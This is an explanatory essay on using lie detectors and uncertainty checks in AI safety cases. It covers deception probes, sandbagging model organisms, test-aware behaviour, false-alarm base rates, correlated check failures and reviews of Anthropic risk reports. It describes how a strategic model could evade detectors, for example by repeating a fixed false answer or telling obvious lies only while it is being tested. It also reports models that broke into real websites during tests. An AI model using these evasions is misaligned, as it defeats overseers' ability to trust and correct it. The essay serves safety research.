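An ordinary uncertainty check can't rule out that a model is knowingly giving false answers, because a model that repeats the same lie can look just like one that knows the answer. The developer would need a lie detector, such as a deception probe or a question about the model's beliefs. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for such detectors.

Under the weak hope, a lie detector is one auditing tool among several. It can be useful even if it detects something that only correlates with lying, such as general misbehaviour, because the aim is to prevent harm, not to establish what the model believes. A model might have a harmful goal without being aware of it, and could then honestly deny having it. Auditors therefore need to look for harmful goals directly, however good their lie detectors are.

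Under the strong hope, a detector would support confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95% chance the model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. This would be useful because the most dangerous models may need to know about their own goals to pursue them consistently across many separate runs. If an auditor catches a model doing something dangerous once, it could be a mistake that is unlikely to recur. Evidence that the model also has a harmful goal would be a better reason to expect more harm.

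Cooney and colleagues conclude that the weak hope is plausible but that the strong one is far out of reach for current methods. For example, suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a particular hidden goal. The model denies it, and a probe doesn't flag the denial. If the probe catches 40% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest denials, the chance falls only to 13%. Those rates are about what the larger probe achieved in its harder test. To bring the chance down to 5%, the probe would have to catch about 79% of lies, or about 95% if the auditor had started at 50%.

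Asking more questions helps only if the probe can detect the goal. Suppose half of the models with such a goal represent it in a way the probe can't read. Even with unlimited questions and no false alarms, the auditor who started with a 20% estimate that the model has the goal could never get below 11%.

### From test results to a claim about belief

Cooney and colleagues sketch what a full argument under the strong hope would look like. Their example of a conclusion is that there is less than a 5% probability that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. In outline, the argument goes as follows:

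1. A red team builds models that lie, and shows that these models believe the opposite of what they claim.
2. A blue team tries to pick out the lies without raising too many false alarms. The results give an estimate of how many lies the detector misses.
3. The developer argues that the models didn't make their lies easier to detect because they were being tested.
4. The developer argues that the red team's lies were at least as hard to detect as any that the real model could have learned during its training.
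5. If all this holds, the estimated miss rate applies to the real model, and the developer can use it to work out how much a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden goal.

The third step is a problem because some frontier models already behave differently when they recognise a test. A capable model could tell obvious lies while researchers evaluate the detector and save subtler ones for later. Cooney and colleagues know of no study of this behaviour in lie detection. They suggest it may be easier to deal with than other kinds of sandbagging, because researchers can easily measure whether a lie evades a detector. The red team could therefore train its models to evade the detector as well as they can, although this might make it harder to verify what the models believe.

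The fourth step is difficult because a red team has much less computing power, data and freedom to vary the training than a frontier developer. Lies from the models it trains may therefore be easier to detect, which would make the detector look better than it is. Training those models directly against the detector might compensate, but nobody knows how much.

### Proving the hidden belief

The first step has a more basic problem, the circularity described earlier. The red team can test a detector only on lies that another method has already exposed, so its tests leave out the lies that no method can expose, which may be the ones that matter most.

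Cooney and colleagues review three kinds of evidence that a red team could use to show that a model holds a belief. *Behavioural evidence* comes from what the model writes or does elsewhere, such as stating the belief in its reasoning or acting on it in another task. *Internal evidence* comes from the model's activations, but current methods for reading beliefs from them are not very reliable. *Instillation evidence* comes from how the model got the belief. If a fact was in the prompt or is very widely known, the researchers can assume that the model has it.

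Instillation evidence seems the least circular of these because it doesn't depend on the model giving itself away. But a model may not fully accept an implausible claim just because the claim is in its prompt, and a model that has learned a fact may not have it in mind when it gives a false answer.

Gathering behavioural evidence can also change the belief being measured. Researchers sometimes write the first words of a model's reply and let the model continue. An opening such as "The answer is" probably doesn't change the model's beliefs, but one that contains part of the answer might.

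Most published model organisms come with little evidence of belief. Taylor and colleagues, who built the sandbagging models for the auditing game, wrote that these models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". One of the best-supported cases is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose weights aren't public. Marks and colleagues trained it in 2025 to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the program that scored its answers. It also exploited biases that weren't part of that training, as one would expect if it had learned the goal and not just how to exploit specific biases.

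If the red team verifies beliefs with one method and keeps only the lies that method can expose, those lies may be unusually easy for other methods to detect too. Researchers could measure this by selecting lies in several ways and comparing how well a detector does on each set.

### What counts as deception

Even when a model clearly has the right information, its false answer may not be the kind of deception that a safety case is about. Smith and colleagues borrow a classification of deception in animals. A stick insect deceives predators just by how it looks. An opossum instinctively plays dead when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs to make the opponent believe something false, and would act differently if the opponent believed something else.

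They argue that detectors matter most for strategic deception, like the poker player's. Developers can measure flattery from a model's behaviour and train it away, but a strategic model might work against such efforts. A detector that works perfectly on strategic deception could also miss reflexes such as flattery, and vice versa. Results from a test set that mixes the two are hard to interpret.

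It is often impossible to tell from a single transcript whether a model is trying to mislead its audience or repeating a learned habit. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, habit is the better explanation. Researchers can run similar experiments on language models by changing what the model has reason to think its audience knows.

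Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem:

- looking for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its motive;
- labelling deception from the model's written reasoning;
- training model organisms;
- collecting cases that arise in ordinary use;
- hoping that detectors trained on simple cases will also work on complex ones.

They think all five are worth pursuing but probably not enough. For example, written reasoning is a sound basis for labels on current models but may not be for future ones.

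There are good reasons to be more optimistic about the first approach. For many factual statements, researchers can establish what a model believes by asking about the fact in many contexts and checking whether the model relies on its answer in other tasks. Knowing that a model doesn't believe what it has just written is useful even if its motive is unclear.

This reply is convincing for facts about the world that researchers can look up, such as drug doses. It is weaker for claims about the model's own goals, and the strong hope mainly concerns such claims. Researchers have no record of a model's goals to check against, so they would have to infer them from the same behaviour that a deceptive model would be trying to control.

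Role-play makes this even harder. A human actor has a real personality behind the role and would drop the role in an emergency, but a language model learned to imitate many different writers, and it isn't clear that it has one real character behind the others. For safety, it may be more useful to ask whether the model would stop playing a deceptive character once the consequences were real. That is hard to test without creating real danger or convincing the model that the danger is real.

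### Low scores and low ability

A developer who claims that a low score means low ability has to show that serious attempts to raise the score failed, and that the same attempts raise the scores of comparable models known to be holding back. Uncertainty checks add little to this evidence, because a model can imitate the varied answers it would give if it really didn't know.

The best evidence so far comes from the auditing game, where training on a single correct example restored the performance of both sandbagging models. A developer using this method should base the safety case on the score after training and add a margin for ability that the training may not have restored. The method requires a correct example, which may not exist for the most advanced tasks.

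A model may also underperform without planning to. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi agrees with Anthropic that conscious sandbagging would probably be discovered over time, but doesn't expect the same for underperformance caused by something like a lack of motivation. Thezvi thinks this already happens to some extent. A lie detector could miss it, because the model might do mediocre work without saying anything false.

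### Rare lies and false alarms

If deceptive answers are rare, even a fairly good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a model gives a million answers, 100 of them deceptive, and a detector catches 80% of the deceptive ones but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would raise 80 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about one flag in 126 would be right. At five minutes each, reviewing all the flags would take about 840 hours.

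The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008% for half of the flags to be right. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low, the developer would have to run the detector on roughly 37,000 answers known to be honest and get no flags. Many published tests of lie detectors are much smaller.

The same detector would still be very useful for deciding what to review. Suppose reviewers have time for only 1,000 answers. If they choose at random from the whole million, they have about a 10% chance of seeing even one deceptive answer. They should expect to see about eight if they choose at random from the flagged answers instead, and they are almost certain to see at least one.

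A safety case may need to show only that a model which lied repeatedly would eventually be caught. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an argument of this general kind. As thezvi summarises it, to succeed even once, a model would have to think about a harmful plan so much that monitors would catch it at least once. Applied to lies, the argument requires that reviewers can recognise a lie when they see one, and that the detector can detect the particular lies this model tells. If the model's lies all share a feature that hides them from the detector, telling more of them doesn't make it more likely to be caught.

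### Combining checks

Developers can catch more lies by combining several weak checks, but only if the checks don't all miss the same lies. If three checks each catch 80% of lies and fail independently, all three miss a lie 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If one strategy defeats all three together, they miss 20%, the same as a single check.

In practice, the checks' failures are probably partly correlated. In the next table, each check still catches 80% of lies overall, but some lies defeat all three, and the checks fail independently on the rest.

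| Share of lies that defeat all three checks | Lies missed by all three, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 5% | 54 |
| 10% | 101 |
| 20% | 200 |

Even a small weakness shared by all the checks can matter more than the number of checks. If 5% of lies defeat every check, adding more checks with the same weakness can't bring the number missed below 50 in 1,000. Extra checks also add false alarms. Three independent checks that each wrongly flag 1% of honest answers would together flag about 3%, or nearly 30,000 in a million.

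The three text-based checks share a weakness, since a model can pass them all by confidently repeating one fixed false answer. A probe could fail for different reasons. The comparison of a probe with self-report on eight model organisms is mildly encouraging, because the two methods did well on different models. But those organisms weren't trained to defeat both methods.

A safety case that relies on several checks should report how often they all fail on the same lie, not just how often each one fails. Researchers can measure this by running every check on the same set of lies. Ideally, the set would include lies from models that a red team has trained to get past all the checks at once, since a strategic model would have reason to evade them all.

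### Unable to game the check, or caught when it tries

A developer can defend a check by arguing either that the model can't yet game it or that the check would work even if the model tried. Clymer and colleagues make a similar distinction for safety cases in general, between arguments that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe and arguments that it is safe even though it could cause one.

The advantage of the argument from inability is that the developer has to show only that the model lacks one of the several abilities it would need to game a check. For a deception probe, that might be control over its activations, which was weak in the models that researchers have tested. Current models might also be unable to maintain a complicated lie through a long interrogation.

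For the simpler checks, the argument has already failed, since repeating a false answer and overstating confidence in it take very little ability.

The argument from inability also applies only to one model at one time, so the developer has to make it again for each new model. It depends on tests of ability, which a model could fail on purpose. A developer who argues that a model can't deceive because it did badly on tests of deception is also claiming that the low scores show low ability.

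The argument that a check works even when a model tries to game it would stay valid for longer, but there is much less evidence for it. The auditing game included no models trained to evade probes, and Cooney and colleagues call tests with such models an important next step. Even a good result would cover only the strategies the red team thought of and could carry out.

### What Anthropic's risk reports rely on

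Anthropic's 2026 risk reports rely heavily on what the models can't do. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 claims that the model can't undermine the company's alignment assessment, partly because it isn't reliable on complex tasks. The *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview lists keeping secrets and reasoning in ways overseers can't read among the relevant capabilities.

The August report's first claim is that models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to evade oversight unnoticed. According to thezvi, the evidence is that the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively. The report acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, and it lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert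 capabilities than Anthropic believes.

thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but doubts that the evidence is worth much, because it comes from tests that a model with covert capabilities might recognise. thezvi also points out that Anthropic didn't notice when models in its own tests had unintended internet access and broke into real websites. It found out only through a later review, which it carried out after similar events at OpenAI.

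Uncertainty checks have no visible role in the August report's main argument. None of its eight claims about misalignment concerns uncertainty or honesty checks. The headings mention an alignment assessment, automated monitoring, sandboxing and reviews of code changes, but no lie detector. Such checks could still contribute to the alignment assessment, but Anthropic doesn't present them as a separate safeguard.

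METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed two of these reports. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. The model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

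In the later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

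Their conclusion supports an argument from inability, so it holds only while models lack the relevant abilities. The August report covers models as of 15 July 2026. By September, Anthropic was describing a newer model, Mythos 5.1, as among the best it had tested at controlling its written reasoning, and the August argument depends partly on models lacking that ability. The argument therefore needs new evidence, though this doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 is dangerous.

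### Uses that survive

Three uses of uncertainty checks don't depend on the model being unable to game them, or on a detector that can read its beliefs.

The checks can screen for honest errors. In the hospital example, the safety case could include the share of accepted answers that pharmacists found to be correct, with regular audits to check that the figure still holds. It should present the checks as a safeguard against mistakes and leave deliberate falsehoods to other safeguards, such as limits on what the model can do without a person's approval.

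Uncertainty checks can also help **choose cases for review**. As the example with a million answers shows, a detector can help reviewers find far more errors in the same time even if nearly all its flags are wrong. Reviewers should spend part of that time on randomly chosen answers that no check has flagged. Otherwise, they will never see the answers of a model that games the checks, or find out how many errors the checks miss.

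Finally, a flag can **prompt an investigation**. An investigator might ask the question again in a fresh context, look for outside facts that the answer implies, or train a copy of the model on a correct example and see what changes. A flag is much more useful for this purpose than a pass, because honest, mistaken and lying models can all pass, but one confirmed lie would refute the claim that a model never knowingly gives false answers.
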